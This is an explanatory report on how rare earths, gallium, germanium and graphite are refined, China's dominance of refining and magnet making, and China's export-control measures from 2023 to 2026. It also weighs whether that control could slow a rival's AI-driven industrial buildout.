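# Control of mineral refining and magnet production as leverage in an industrial race

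## How the materials are refined and who refines them

Manufacturers use rare earths, gallium, germanium and graphite, mostly in small amounts, in electric motors, chips, optical fibre and batteries. China refines most of the world's supply of all four and makes nearly all of the strongest permanent magnets. Since 2023 its government has also restricted their export, mainly by requiring licences. The question is whether a country in that position could slow a rival's physical buildout when AI makes industry grow very fast.

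A takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities, and then the economy, grow far faster than before. An industrial explosion is the part of a takeoff in which robots and AI become able to build more factories and robots with little human labour, so physical production grows very fast. In an economy whose output doubles in a year, a country that went six months without motors would fall much further behind than it would today. The length of such a shortage would depend largely on refining, which covers all the steps that turn mined ore or concentrate into a pure oxide, metal or battery-grade material.

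### From ore to magnet

The rare earths are seventeen chemically similar metals that occur together in ore. They are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to be worth mining. Four of them matter most for magnets. Manufacturers combine neodymium and praseodymium, two of the lighter and more plentiful rare earths, with iron and boron to make NdFeB magnets, the strongest permanent magnets in common use. Dysprosium and terbium, both heavy rare earths, are scarcer, and adding small amounts of them keeps the magnets working at high temperature.

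Hard-rock mines such as Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia, Mountain Pass in California and Mount Weld in Australia yield mostly the light rare earth elements. The heavy ones come largely from clays in southern China and across the border in Myanmar. *Rare Earth Elements*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), describes the route from both kinds of deposit to the finished magnet.

At a hard-rock mine, the first step is to concentrate the ore. Crushers and mills break up the rock, and the plant separates the valuable grains from the waste by gravity, with magnets, and by froth flotation, in which the grains cling to bubbles and float off. Clays don't require these steps because the rare earths sit loosely on the clay's surface. Miners wash them off with a salt or acid solution, often by pumping it straight into the hillside. This method is cheap, but it poisons the groundwater where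 nobody supervises it closely.

The minerals in a hard-rock concentrate resist ordinary acid, so the plant next breaks them down with heat and strong acid or alkali (cracking) and then dissolves the rare earths out of the residue (leaching). Thorium and uranium often occur in the same ore, which leaves the operator with radioactive waste to store. After removing iron and other impurities, the operator precipitates a mixed rare earth carbonate or oxalate, a stable powder that is easy to ship. Mines and refineries trade a good deal of material in this form.

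The powder still contains every rare earth that was in the ore, and pulling them apart is the hardest step in the chain. Refiners do it by solvent extraction. They dissolve the mixture in acid, stir it together with an oily solvent that contains an extracting chemical, and let the two liquids settle into layers. Each element ends up split between the layers in a slightly different proportion. Chemists measure the difference with a separation factor, which for neodymium and praseodymium is

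β = (Nd in solvent ÷ Nd in acid) ÷ (Pr in solvent ÷ Pr in acid).

If β were exactly 1, no amount of stirring would separate the two elements. They are neighbours in the periodic table, and their β is not much more than 1. *Separation of Adjacent Light Rare Earth Elements Using Silica Gel*, a chemistry paper, gives values of 1.38 and 1.55 for two standard industrial extractants.

At the higher of the two separation factors, 1.55, an acid layer with equal amounts of both elements is in balance with a solvent layer that holds 1.55 parts of neodymium to one of praseodymium, or 61% neodymium. A second ideal stage raises the ratio to 1.55², or 2.4 to one, which is 71% neodymium. Five stages give 90%, ten give nearly 99%, and sixteen give 99.9%. The refiner also wants clean praseodymium from the other end of the row, which takes about as many stages again. The minimum for 99.9% purity at both ends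 is ln(999 × 999) ÷ ln β, where β is the separation factor. That comes to 32 stages at a factor of 1.55 and 43 at 1.38. Lanthanum and terbium are much further apart in the series. *Terbium sisters*, a review of terbium isotopes, reports a factor of about 800 for that pair, for which the same formula gives a minimum of just over two stages.

Those minimums assume that no product is drawn from the circuit. A working circuit needs many more stages, and it makes only one cut, between two neighbouring elements. A plant that separates a mixed feed into ten oxides needs nine cuts, some of them easier than this one, and hundreds of tanks. Refiners skip a cut when they can. Magnets can use neodymium and praseodymium together, so much of the supply is sold as a mixed oxide, NdPr, but buyers who need pure dysprosium must have it separated from its neighbours. NdPr averaged USD 69 per kilogram in 2025,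 according to *Rare Earths*, an annual commodity summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS) (Johnston, 2026).

With so many tanks in series, a small error in acidity or flow in one spreads to the rest. The right settings also differ from ore to ore, and the IEA lists a considerable lack of data on how particular feeds behave among the obstacles for new refiners. Chinese plants mostly use hydrochloric acid in cheap PVC tanks, while the refineries in France and Estonia use nitric acid, which requires stainless steel and adds to the cost gap between Chinese and other plants.

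Makers of catalysts and glass can use the oxides directly, but magnet makers need metal. Refiners produce neodymium and praseodymium metal by dissolving the oxide in molten salt and passing a current through it. Electricity is one of the largest costs of this process, and the designs of the most efficient electrolytic cells are closely held and hard to obtain outside China. Refiners usually make dysprosium and terbium metal in a vacuum furnace, where a more reactive metal such as calcium strips away the elements bonded to them.

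The magnet maker melts the rare-earth metal with iron, boron and traces of other additives, such as gallium, and pours the melt over a cooled, spinning wheel, where it freezes into thin flakes. Gas jets mill the flakes to a fine powder. A press then squeezes the powder into a block inside a strong magnetic field, so that the grains line up and pull in the same direction, and a furnace sinters the block, heating the grains until they fuse without fully melting. The maker then cuts and coats the block and magnetises it with a pulse. Bonded magnets, in which a plastic binder holds the powder together, are cheaper, but motors for electric cars and wind turbines use sintered magnets. A rare earth is a commodity up to the metal stage, whereas a sintered magnet is a custom part with a specified shape and strength. Furnace schedules and precision cutting are largely matters of practice that a new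 factory's staff have to learn for themselves.

A magnet fails when heat and an opposing magnetic field reverse the magnetization of its grains, and the reversal tends to start at a grain's outer surface. Dysprosium and terbium, the scarcest materials in the magnet, make the grains harder to reverse. The older method melts them into the alloy, which spreads them throughout each grain, including the interior, where they do little good. In grain boundary diffusion, the maker coats the finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heats it, so that the atoms move inward along the boundaries between grains and form a thin shell around each one. The magnet then withstands the same heat with much less dysprosium, but the method suits thin magnets best because the atoms penetrate only a few millimetres.

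A country short of dysprosium would therefore badly want this technique but have trouble getting it. The process is subject to many patents and patent lawsuits, and Chinese export controls cover both the technology and the machines. The IEA found only one equipment supplier outside China, which charges around twelve times the Chinese price and takes longer to deliver.

### Gallium, germanium and graphite

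Producers recover gallium only as a by-product of making something else, nearly always alumina, the white oxide from which smelters make aluminium. Alumina refineries dissolve bauxite ore in hot caustic soda, which also dissolves the gallium in the ore. Because the refinery reuses the liquid, the gallium builds up until it is worth extracting. To extract it, the refinery has to add a recovery circuit, typically columns of resin that capture the gallium, and then turn the result into crude metal. Specialist firms purify the crude metal much further before it can go into chip wafers.

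*Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), another of the USGS summaries, puts the average gallium content of bauxite at just 50 parts per million, or 50 grams per tonne of ore. Even so, the world's bauxite holds more than a million tonnes of gallium, enough for over a thousand years of output at the 2025 rate. The equipment to recover it is scarce, and alumina refineries have little reason to install it because gallium adds little to their earnings.

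Germanium's economics are much the same, though it comes from different host materials. According to the USGS, producers leach it from zinc-refining residues or the ash of certain coals, precipitate a concentrate, react the concentrate with chlorine and distil the product. Manufacturers use the distilled liquid, germanium tetrachloride, directly in optical fibre, or refiners convert it to oxide and metal for infrared lenses and satellite solar cells. Few zinc smelters invest in germanium recovery because, according to the market data firm S&P Global (2026), they would usually rather spend the money on extracting more zinc. Higher prices can lead more plants to add recovery circuits for both metals, but once every suitable host plant has one, output can grow only as fast as production of alumina, zinc or coal.

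Battery graphite, the negative electrode material in most lithium-ion cells, comes from two sources. One is natural flake graphite, which miners dig up and concentrate by flotation. Processors grind the flakes into tiny spheres that pack well, then purify them with heat or strong acids, often hydrofluoric acid. The other source is coke left over from oil refining or coal tar. Manufacturers heat this coke in furnaces at nearly 3,000 °C until its carbon atoms rearrange into graphite. This process uses a lot of electricity but no mined graphite, so a country with cheap power and no graphite deposits could in principle make its own.

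### China's share at each step

The most recent figures come mainly from the IEA and the USGS, and they do not always match. By Johnston's count, China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes of rare earth oxide in 2025, or 69%, based on the official Chinese quota and excluding undocumented mining. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, gives 59%, citing the IEA's latest annual outlook. The most likely explanation is that the IEA counts only the four magnet elements, while the USGS counts all rare earths, including large amounts of cheap cerium and lanthanum. For refining, the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts China's share at 85% in 2025, and BOFIT puts it at 84%. The latest figure for magnets is for 2024 and comes from the IEA's *Rare earth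 elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*.

*Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) notes that there is no reliable total for world germanium output because most producers do not publish their figures. For natural graphite, the text of *Graphite (Natural)* (Stewart, 2026) gives China 82% of world mining, but the tonnages in the same summary work out at 78%.

| Material | China's share of mining | China's share of refining | China's share of magnet making | World output | Approximate market value | Sources |
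|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | 59–69% (2025) | 84–85% (2025) | 94% of sintered magnets (2024) | 390,000 t of oxide mined (2025) | USD 6.4 billion (2024) | IEA, IEA, BOFIT, Johnston |
| Gallium | By-product | 99% of crude metal (2025) | – | 900 t (2025) | USD 0.5 billion | Schnebele |
| Germanium | By-product | Over 90% of capacity | – | No reliable figure | Unknown; US imports were USD 66 million (2025) | S&P Global, Tolcin |
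| Graphite | 78–82% of natural graphite (2025) | 94% of battery grade | – | 1.8 million t of natural graphite (2025) | USD 1.8 billion for natural graphite | Stewart, BOFIT |

The values for gallium and graphite are world tonnage multiplied by the average price of US imports, so they are rough. The gallium figure is probably too high, since the IEA reports that gallium now sells in Europe for about five times its price inside China.

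China has a larger share of refining and magnet production than of mining. It has roughly half of the world's known rare earth reserves, and in 2024 it mined 60% of the magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the sintered magnets. Graphite follows a similar pattern. IISD (2026), a Canadian research institute, puts China's share of natural graphite mining at 78.6% in 2015 and 78% in 2024, almost unchanged after a decade of new mines in China and elsewhere. China's share of battery-grade material is 94%.

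Much of the rise comes from ore mined in other countries. Myanmar mined more than 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, and has sent its ore to Chinese refineries for decades. A new mine in a third country does little for that country's independence if its concentrate also goes to China for refining. Refineries do best near magnet factories, which buy their output steadily and support suppliers of furnaces, presses and spare parts. Strategists call a step a chokepoint when one country controls it and others cannot quickly replace or avoid it. By market share, refining and magnet making fit this description much better than mining does. But even refining can shift to other countries. New projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia brought China's share of rare earth refining down from above 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025.

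These are also very small markets. The world produced 900 tonnes of gallium in 2025, which would fit on about forty lorries. The IEA put the total volume of rare earths in 2024 at 194,000 tonnes, measured as contained metal. (That is well below the USGS mining figure, partly because of the weight of the oxygen in the oxide and probably partly because some cerium and lanthanum is mined but not sold.) The four magnet elements made up about half of the 194,000 tonnes and 96% of the value. Refiners therefore face what the industry calls the basket problem: they earn nearly all their money on about half their product and have to dispose of the rest, and to get more dysprosium they have to process more of everything else too.

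The market is so small that one large plant can change the world price, which makes private investors wary of building one. It also means that a government willing to lose money for some years can take over the market at a cost that is tiny relative to its budget.

### How the concentration arose

From the 1960s into the 1980s most of the world's rare earths came from Mountain Pass. Chinese producers then undercut it, helped by Bayan Obo, where rare earths are mined alongside iron ore. In the 1990s a pipeline at Mountain Pass repeatedly spilled slightly radioactive waste water into the desert. The owner stopped separating rare earths there in 1998 and stopped mining in 2002. Molycorp revived the site after Chinese export quotas raised prices as much as tenfold from 2010, but went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell back. The next owner, MP Materials, restarted the mine but at first sold its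 concentrate to China, so the United States refined little of what it mined. According to Johnston's figures, the country mined 42,400 tonnes of oxide in concentrate in 2021 and made 120 tonnes of refined compounds and metals. By 2025 it was mining 51,000 tonnes and refining 8,900. Japan's share of the world's sintered magnet production also fell, from about half in 2005, when China made the other half, to around 5% in 2024.

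Chinese policy did much to bring this about. The government set mining quotas from 2006, extended them to smelting and separation in 2012, and gradually concentrated the quotas in six state-owned groups, which had become two by early 2024. It also gave the industry electricity below market rates, preferential access to land, and research grants. For years officials tolerated pollution that would have closed a plant in California, both from acid leaching in the southern hills and from illegal mines that paid for no clean-up. As Chinese firms expanded, producers elsewhere gave up. Gallium is the clearest example. Chinese capacity for crude gallium grew from 140 tonnes a year in 2010 to about 600 by 2016 (Jaskula, 2019, *Gallium*), which created a large surplus. Kazakhstan stopped production in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. Chinese capacity has since grown to 1,600 tonnes a year,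 against world output of 900, so a new producer elsewhere would have to compete with some 700 tonnes of idle Chinese capacity.

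## China's export controls from 2023 to 2026

A large share of refining gives a government leverage only if it can decide which foreign buyers receive the product. China does this mainly through export licences. Since August 2023 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has introduced licence requirements for gallium, germanium and seven rare earths, kept them for the most sensitive kinds of graphite, and banned the export of rare earth processing technology. By December 2026 it had suspended some of its strictest rules against the United States and was tightening others against Japan.

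### How a licence works

The present system rests on the *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in September 2024 and which took effect that December. It covers "dual-use items", meaning goods, technologies and services with civilian uses that also have military uses or could add to military potential. Exporters need a licence for anything on the dual-use list, and customs officers do not release the goods without one.

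The basic licence allows one shipment of one item to one end user and lasts at most a year. A Chinese magnet maker that supplies a German motor factory every month would need twelve a year. Each application includes the contract, a technical description of the goods, and documents showing who will use them and for what. MOFCOM can also demand a certificate from the end user's own government. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the goods on without permission. If the buyer or the use changes, the exporter must stop shipping, return the licence and apply again.

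MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide on an export application. The count starts only when MOFCOM accepts the application, and the count stops while officials consult experts, appraise the goods or inspect the end user. No deadline applies to exports that need the State Council's approval, or to buyers on MOFCOM's watch list of foreign firms whose end use it could not verify. A separate control list names firms that Chinese exporters may not supply without special permission.

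Under rules like these, a delay can stop production just as a ban would. A factory with a month's stock of magnets stops in the fifth week, whether MOFCOM has refused the licence or hasn't answered. Unlike refusal, delay lets officials apply pressure without announcing anything, speed up or slow down approvals for a single country or firm, and end the pressure without repealing anything. The applications also show officials in detail which foreign factories depend on which materials.

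A general licence removes much of this uncertainty. It allows repeated shipments to one or more end users for up to three years, but only exporters with a working compliance system, a record of exporting the item and fairly stable customers can apply. MOFCOM (2025) confirmed on 18 December that it had approved a number of general licences, more than eight months after it began licensing the heavy rare earths. Two weeks earlier, when a reporter asked how many companies had received rare earth licences since late October, MOFCOM (2025) gave no figure. It said it had promptly approved all compliant civilian applications, a claim outsiders cannot check without a count of applications and refusals.

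### From gallium to processing technology, 2023–24

MOFCOM announced controls on gallium and germanium on 3 July 2023 and began requiring export licences on 1 August. The IEA's *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control of Items Related to Gallium* lists eight gallium materials, including the metal, gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, and six germanium materials, including germanium tetrachloride. MOFCOM said the controls were meant to protect national security and interests. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *China Places Export Controls On Raw Materials Used In Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023), describes them as probably a response to the chip controls that the United States and its allies had imposed since 2022.

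New Chinese export controls on graphite, which had been under temporary controls since 2006, took effect on 1 December 2023. Three highly sensitive types, including the spherical graphite used in batteries, went onto the dual-use list, while five less sensitive ones, such as carbon electrodes for steel furnaces, no longer needed a licence (Zhong, 2023). *New graphite export controls come into force* (Zhu and Zhong, 2023) reports that MOFCOM described the controls as aimed at no particular country. The ministry had approved several applications by 14 December, according to *Multiple Graphite Material Export Applications Approved by Ministry of Commerce* (Shanghai Metals Market, 2023). A licence requirement therefore need not interrupt supply for long if officials want to allow exports.

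On 21 December 2023, China banned outright the export of technology for extracting and separating rare earths, for making their metals and alloys, and for preparing some of the magnets, Reuters reported. The IEA's *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited from Export and Restricted for Export* also lists the synthesis of the extractants used in separation. Fastmarkets' *China adds technology, machinery for rare earth magnet production* reports that the ban formalised restrictions on magnet technology and machinery that had existed for many years. Because the ban covered technology rather than materials, it took no dysprosium off the market, but it makes Chinese refining harder to replace and so could lengthen any later shortage.

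On 3 December 2024 China imposed export controls aimed specifically at the United States. Notice No. 46 (MOFCOM 2024) prohibited the export of any dual-use item to American military users or for military uses. It also barred, "in principle", the export of gallium, germanium, antimony (a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants) and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to any American buyer, and imposed stricter checks on graphite exports. Li (2024) described the notice as a tit-for-tat reply to new US restrictions on the chip industry. According to the law firm Pillsbury, anyone in any country who passes the prohibited Chinese goods on to the United States is liable under Chinese law.

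### Seven rare earths and their magnets

In February 2025 MOFCOM added certain tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products to the licensing system. It added seven rare earths on 4 April, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) covers samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Exporters had been able to ship gallium before its controls began, but the rare earth controls took effect the day they were announced.

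The list covers these elements as metals, alloys, oxides and other compounds, and as sputtering targets, which chipmakers use to deposit thin films. It also covers samarium-cobalt magnets and any NdFeB magnet that contains dysprosium or terbium. Neodymium and praseodymium are not on the list, so a plain NdFeB magnet for a loudspeaker needs no licence, but a heat-resistant one for a car motor usually does. The two look alike, and customs officers hold goods when they doubt a declaration, so uncontrolled magnets can be delayed too.

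MOFCOM later exempted electronic components and products made by further processing the magnets, according to Pillsbury. A foreign manufacturer that cannot get a licence for magnets may be able to buy a finished component from a Chinese factory instead. The exemption keeps some foreign assembly lines running, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to buy more complete products from China.

### The October 2025 package

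On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM announced a much wider set of controls. One announcement added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, which brought the number of controlled rare earths to twelve of the seventeen. Others covered superhard materials, high-performance lithium batteries, cathode materials, synthetic graphite for battery anodes, and the machines that make them.

Two further announcements covered the equipment and know-how needed to build a rival industry. MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 56 of 2025* (2025) lists refinery equipment by type and size, including roasting kilns, settling and crystallising tanks, and solvent extraction tanks with mixing chambers of 0.5 to 14.2 cubic metres. Pillsbury's summary of the list also includes furnaces, presses, diffusion equipment for magnets, and the standard extractants. No. 62 extended the controls on know-how to the assembly, repair and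 upgrading of production lines. It defined "export" so broadly that teaching, joint research, consulting or taking a job with a foreign firm could count. It also covered otherwise uncontrolled goods if the exporter knew they would substantially help a rare earth operation abroad.

No. 61 was the extraterritorial rule, a control that reaches goods made abroad because they contain the controlling country's materials or use its technology. China had never before required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for trade between two other countries, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* (2025). The full text, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required one in three situations:

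- A company outside China re-exports listed rare earth materials or magnets that came from China.
- A company outside China exports a foreign-made magnet, sputtering target or magnet-containing part in which listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of the value.
- A company outside China exports listed items that it made with Chinese mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology.

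The threshold in the second case is only 0.1% of the product's value, so a $500 motor assembly would reach it with 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium or terbium. Neodymium does not count because it is not on the rule's list of rare earths. Each seller had to give the next buyer a declaration of compliance stating the percentage, and the buyer had to recalculate it for its own product. The same amount of material makes up a smaller share of a more valuable product, so a $20,000 machine would need $20 worth of the listed materials to reach the threshold.

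The notice also sorted applications by end use. MOFCOM would in principle refuse exports to foreign militaries, exports for military use, and exports to companies on its control or watch lists, including subsidiaries in which they held half the shares or more. It would decide case by case on goods for developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller or memory chips with 256 or more layers, for the equipment and materials used to make such chips, and for research on AI with potential military uses. The 14-nanometre threshold covers all of today's leading AI processors. The clause gave MOFCOM a say over the magnets inside chipmaking machines and the targets those machines consume, including shipments from one foreign country to another, but it did not control the chips themselves.

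It is less clear how MOFCOM would have enforced this. It has no customs officers at foreign ports, so its main sanction would probably have been to put violators on the control list and cut off their Chinese supplies. That threat is serious for a Japanese or German magnet maker that buys dysprosium from China, but much less so for a firm with no Chinese inputs. Such a firm might still fall under the clause on Chinese technology.

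### Suspensions and new listings

Most of the package never took effect. Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea in late October 2025 and agreed to a truce with concessions on both sides. On 7 November MOFCOM suspended all the October measures described above until 10 November 2026. By then, only the part of No. 61 on re-exporting Chinese goods had clearly come into force, about four weeks before the suspension. On 9 November 2026 MOFCOM extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving further details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

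MOFCOM also suspended its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States on 9 November 2025. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). American civilian buyers can therefore still obtain the two metals, but their suppliers need the licences introduced in 2023, and two-month extensions offer little security to a company planning a chip factory. The suspension never covered the ban on sales to the US military, which remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

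The truce did not cover the April 2025 licence requirements, so exports of the heavy rare earths and the magnets that contain them still needed case-by-case approval. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, lists the requirements as in force with no end date.

The truce didn't prevent new measures either. On 8 June 2026 the US Department of Defense added 80 Chinese parent companies and 188 affiliates to its list of Chinese military companies, among them the carmaker BYD, the battery maker CATL, and Alibaba and Baidu. On 22 June MOFCOM put ten American firms on its control list, calling this a reciprocal countermeasure. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* names eight defence-oriented firms, including makers of drones and military radar, and two rare earth companies: MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine, and USA Rare Earth, which is building a magnet supply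 chain in Oklahoma. Nobody in any country may supply these firms with Chinese dual-use items without special permission from MOFCOM.

Shanghai Metals Market considered the listing largely symbolic for China's own magnet exports but expected MP Materials and USA Rare Earth to lose access to Chinese processing chemicals and technical help. How much they lose probably depends on whether the suspension of No. 56 ends in January, because many of the tanks, furnaces and extractants for a rare earth plant entered the dual-use list only through No. 56. If the suspension ends, other American firms would need a licence for these goods, while MP Materials and USA Rare Earth would face a ban.

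### Japan in 2026

China used the same instruments more forcefully against Japan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi made remarks about Taiwan that Beijing took as a hint that Japan might intervene militarily. Shipments of some critical minerals to Japan slowed soon afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). On 6 January 2026 China formally banned the export of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, for military uses, and for any other use that adds to Japan's military capabilities. The last category is open-ended, and GvW's *China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to Japanese Military* (2026) concludes that the measure goes beyond the 2024 notice on the United States. Like that notice, the measure makes re-exporters anywhere liable.

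MOFCOM then named specific companies. On 24 February it put 20 Japanese entities on its export control list and 20 on its watch list (Jiang and Xiong, 2026). On 29 June it added another 20 to each list, according to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026). The watch list includes the carmaker Subaru and the engineering company Mitsui E&S. MOFCOM has confirmed that the usual time limit on licence reviews does not apply to companies on the watch list.

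A MOFCOM spokesperson said in June that the listings would not affect normal trade and that law-abiding Japanese firms had no cause for concern. But Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw materials in the first half of 2026, 82% less than a year earlier, and received none from China in four of the six months. These figures are from Japan's finance ministry, as reported in English in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026). No published rule forbids selling dysprosium to a civilian motor maker in Japan, so slow or withheld licences are the most likely explanation for the drop.

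The decline was more uneven for other materials. Chinese magnet exports to Japan were 52% below the previous year's level in July but only 17% below it in August, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026). In August, exports of natural flake graphite were down 37% and those of unwrought tungsten 95%. The decline may not be entirely specific to Japan. China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) put June shipments of rare earths and related products 44% lower for Japan and 49% lower for the United States, which had a truce with China. But those totals combine the tonnages of many different products, so they are a poor guide to dysprosium exports. The controls on Japan were still in place on 21 October, when China's Foreign Ministry defended them after a report that Tokyo had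 sought American help over a possible yttrium shortage.

The main measures stood as follows on 5 December 2026.

| Date | What the measure covers | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2023 | Gallium and germanium | Licence | In force |
| 1 December 2023 | Sensitive graphite, including spherical graphite | Licence | In force |
| 21 December 2023 | Rare earth processing and magnet technology | Ban | In force |
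| 3 December 2024 | All dual-use items for the US military | Ban | In force |
| 3 December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US; stricter graphite checks | Ban in principle; extra checks for graphite | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| 4 February 2025 | Tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium items | Licence | In force |
| 4 April 2025 | Seven rare earths and magnets containing samarium, dysprosium or terbium | Licence | In force |
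| 9 October 2025 (announced) | Five more rare earths, battery and superhard materials, equipment, technology | Licence | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| 9 October 2025 (announced) | Extraterritorial rule on rare earths | Licence | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| 6 January 2026 | Dual-use items that serve Japan's military | Ban | In force |
| 24 February and 29 June 2026 | 80 Japanese entities | 40 on the control list, 40 on the watch list | In force |
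| 22 June 2026 | Ten US firms | Control list | In force |

### China's stated reasons

In nearly every announcement, China states that the controls are meant to safeguard national security and interests and to meet international obligations such as the non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. When the April 2025 controls came out, a MOFCOM spokesperson added that the seven rare earths have both military and civil uses and that controlling such materials is common international practice, according to Xinhua's *China announces export control measures on certain rare earth-related items* (2025). In October MOFCOM cited frequent military conflicts around the world and said the controls were "not export bans". It promised to approve compliant applications for civilian use and said it had notified other governments in advance.

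MOFCOM also accused Washington of a double standard. The US control list has more than 3,000 entries, against about 900 on China's, and the lowest US threshold for foreign-made goods is 0%, stricter than China's 0.1%. The spokesperson also complained about the US "Affiliates Rule", which had just extended American restrictions to thousands of Chinese companies. Even so, MOFCOM presented the October package as a routine refinement of China's system, not as retaliation. MOFCOM (2026) was more direct about Japan, saying that Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan had prompted the January measure.

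The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) found the terms of the October controls similar to those of US rules on foreign-made goods, but objected that they covered a wide range of commercial items without reference to any national security use. The suspensions partly support both the security and the bargaining explanations. MOFCOM kept the ban on sales to the American military throughout the truce, which fits a security motive. Bargaining better explains why it suspended the ban on gallium sales to civilian buyers and the whole extraterritorial rule as part of a trade deal, since neither gallium nor dysprosium had become less useful in weapons.

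## The view that control of refining can hold back a rival

Some analysts think export controls like China's could be used not only for bargaining but also to hold back a rival's industry for years. They note that refined rare earths, gallium, germanium and graphite cost their buyers very little, yet huge industries need them and cannot quickly buy them elsewhere.

### The case for a long squeeze

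Matthews (2025) made this case in *China’s rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington’s military primacy*, which the London think tank Chatham House published eleven days after the April 2025 controls. He argued that the United States can stop China from buying the most advanced chips, but China can cut the same supply chain further upstream. The electric motors in the F-35 fighter need dysprosium, and jet engines, precision lasers and high-frequency radar need yttrium. A long shortage would also affect machine tool makers and, in turn, the factories Washington hopes to use to rebuild American manufacturing. Matthews expected allies to be of limited help because China can aim its controls at any country that assists the United States. China's 2026 measures against Japan show that it can single out one ally, though that dispute was over Taiwan.

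Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 report from an American research firm, applies the argument to AI. It divides the AI industry into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and scores each side from 0 to 4, mostly by market share. The United States and its partners dominate chips, cloud computing and software, while China dominates raw materials and connected devices such as drones and robots. Rhodium Group concludes that China has enough leverage to throttle American use of AI in physical machines. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials, and its factories consume more than half of the world's magnet rare earths, which gives companies another reason to build new refineries there.

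Germanium is the main example in Rhodium Group's report. A rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more optical fibre than an ordinary rack of servers, and the core of the fibre contains germanium. A shortage of this one raw material could therefore stall data centres. The report does not estimate how much a given shortage would reduce the supply of fibre, so the example shows how the harm could spread but not how large it would be.

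Some of its other evidence concerns manufacturing more than minerals. It cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that replacing every Chinese component in Tesla's second-generation Optimus, a humanoid robot, would raise the cost from $46,000 to $131,000. Those components include motors, sensors and batteries, which would be hard to replace cheaply even if every refined metal were freely on sale. Rhodium Group also overstates the case in writing that nearly all magnets contain dysprosium or terbium, since plain NdFeB magnets contain neither.

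The report acknowledges that China may be unable to enforce its October 2025 extraterritorial rule at scale, but predicts that the threat of selective enforcement will change how foreign firms and governments behave.

The IEA reaches a similar view. It assesses each material by how concentrated its supply is, how few substitutes it has and how important it is across several uses. It finds gallium, the magnet rare earths, yttrium, graphite, tungsten, tellurium, cobalt and germanium among the most exposed.

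### What "at risk" counts

The IEA estimates that full Chinese controls on rare earths would put USD 6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is about a thousand times the value of the rare earth market.

To estimate the value of the sales at risk, the IEA took the tonnes of magnet used outside China in 24 kinds of product, including cars, smartphones, wind turbines, fighter jets and data centre servers. It divided the tonnes by the amount in each unit to get the number of units, then multiplied by the price. It assumed that China had brought the October 2025 controls fully into force and refused the licences, so that none of these products could be sold. Cars account for over USD 3 trillion of the total. Portable electronics account for more than USD 1 trillion, and aircraft, trucks and trains together account for more than another USD 1 trillion. Defence equipment adds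 almost USD 600 billion and data centre servers over USD 350 billion.

The total includes the whole price of each product, however little magnet it contains. The IEA estimates that a tripling of rare earth prices would add 0.1% to the cost of a car, which implies that a $40,000 car contains about $20 worth. If the car maker cannot get that $20 of material, the full $40,000 goes into the total.

This makes the figure a measure of exposure. It would be a forecast of loss only if China refused every licence for a year, nobody had stocks, and no manufacturer could redesign a product or find another supplier. The IEA obscures this by calling parts of the total "direct economic losses". It also compares the total with the combined GDP of the countries outside China, putting it at almost 10%, but sales and GDP measure different things. The price of a car includes steel, glass and parts that the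 car maker bought from other firms, while GDP counts only the value each firm adds.

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions* (2026), Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues counted value added instead. They found that 34 of 405 American industries rely on rare earths, and that the dependent part of their output came to $155 billion in 2017, or 0.8% of GDP. The IEA's figure for the United States is over $1.5 trillion, roughly 5% of GDP.

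Value at risk can also understate the loss. Bogmans and colleagues point out that it leaves out the damage to firms that supply the affected industries or buy from them. The IEA also counts services that depend on the missing goods, such as cloud computing on servers, and thinks the full loss could be several times larger than the direct one. That seems too pessimistic for the first year or two, because the servers, motors and lorries already in use would keep running. A cut in magnet supply mainly stops a country from adding to its machines, so it would hurt an economy trying to double its stock sooner than one replacing a few old machines each year.

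The IEA estimates that if all trade in battery-grade graphite stopped, more than USD 300 billion a year of production outside China would be at risk. The same cautions apply to this estimate.

### The cost of losing a supplier

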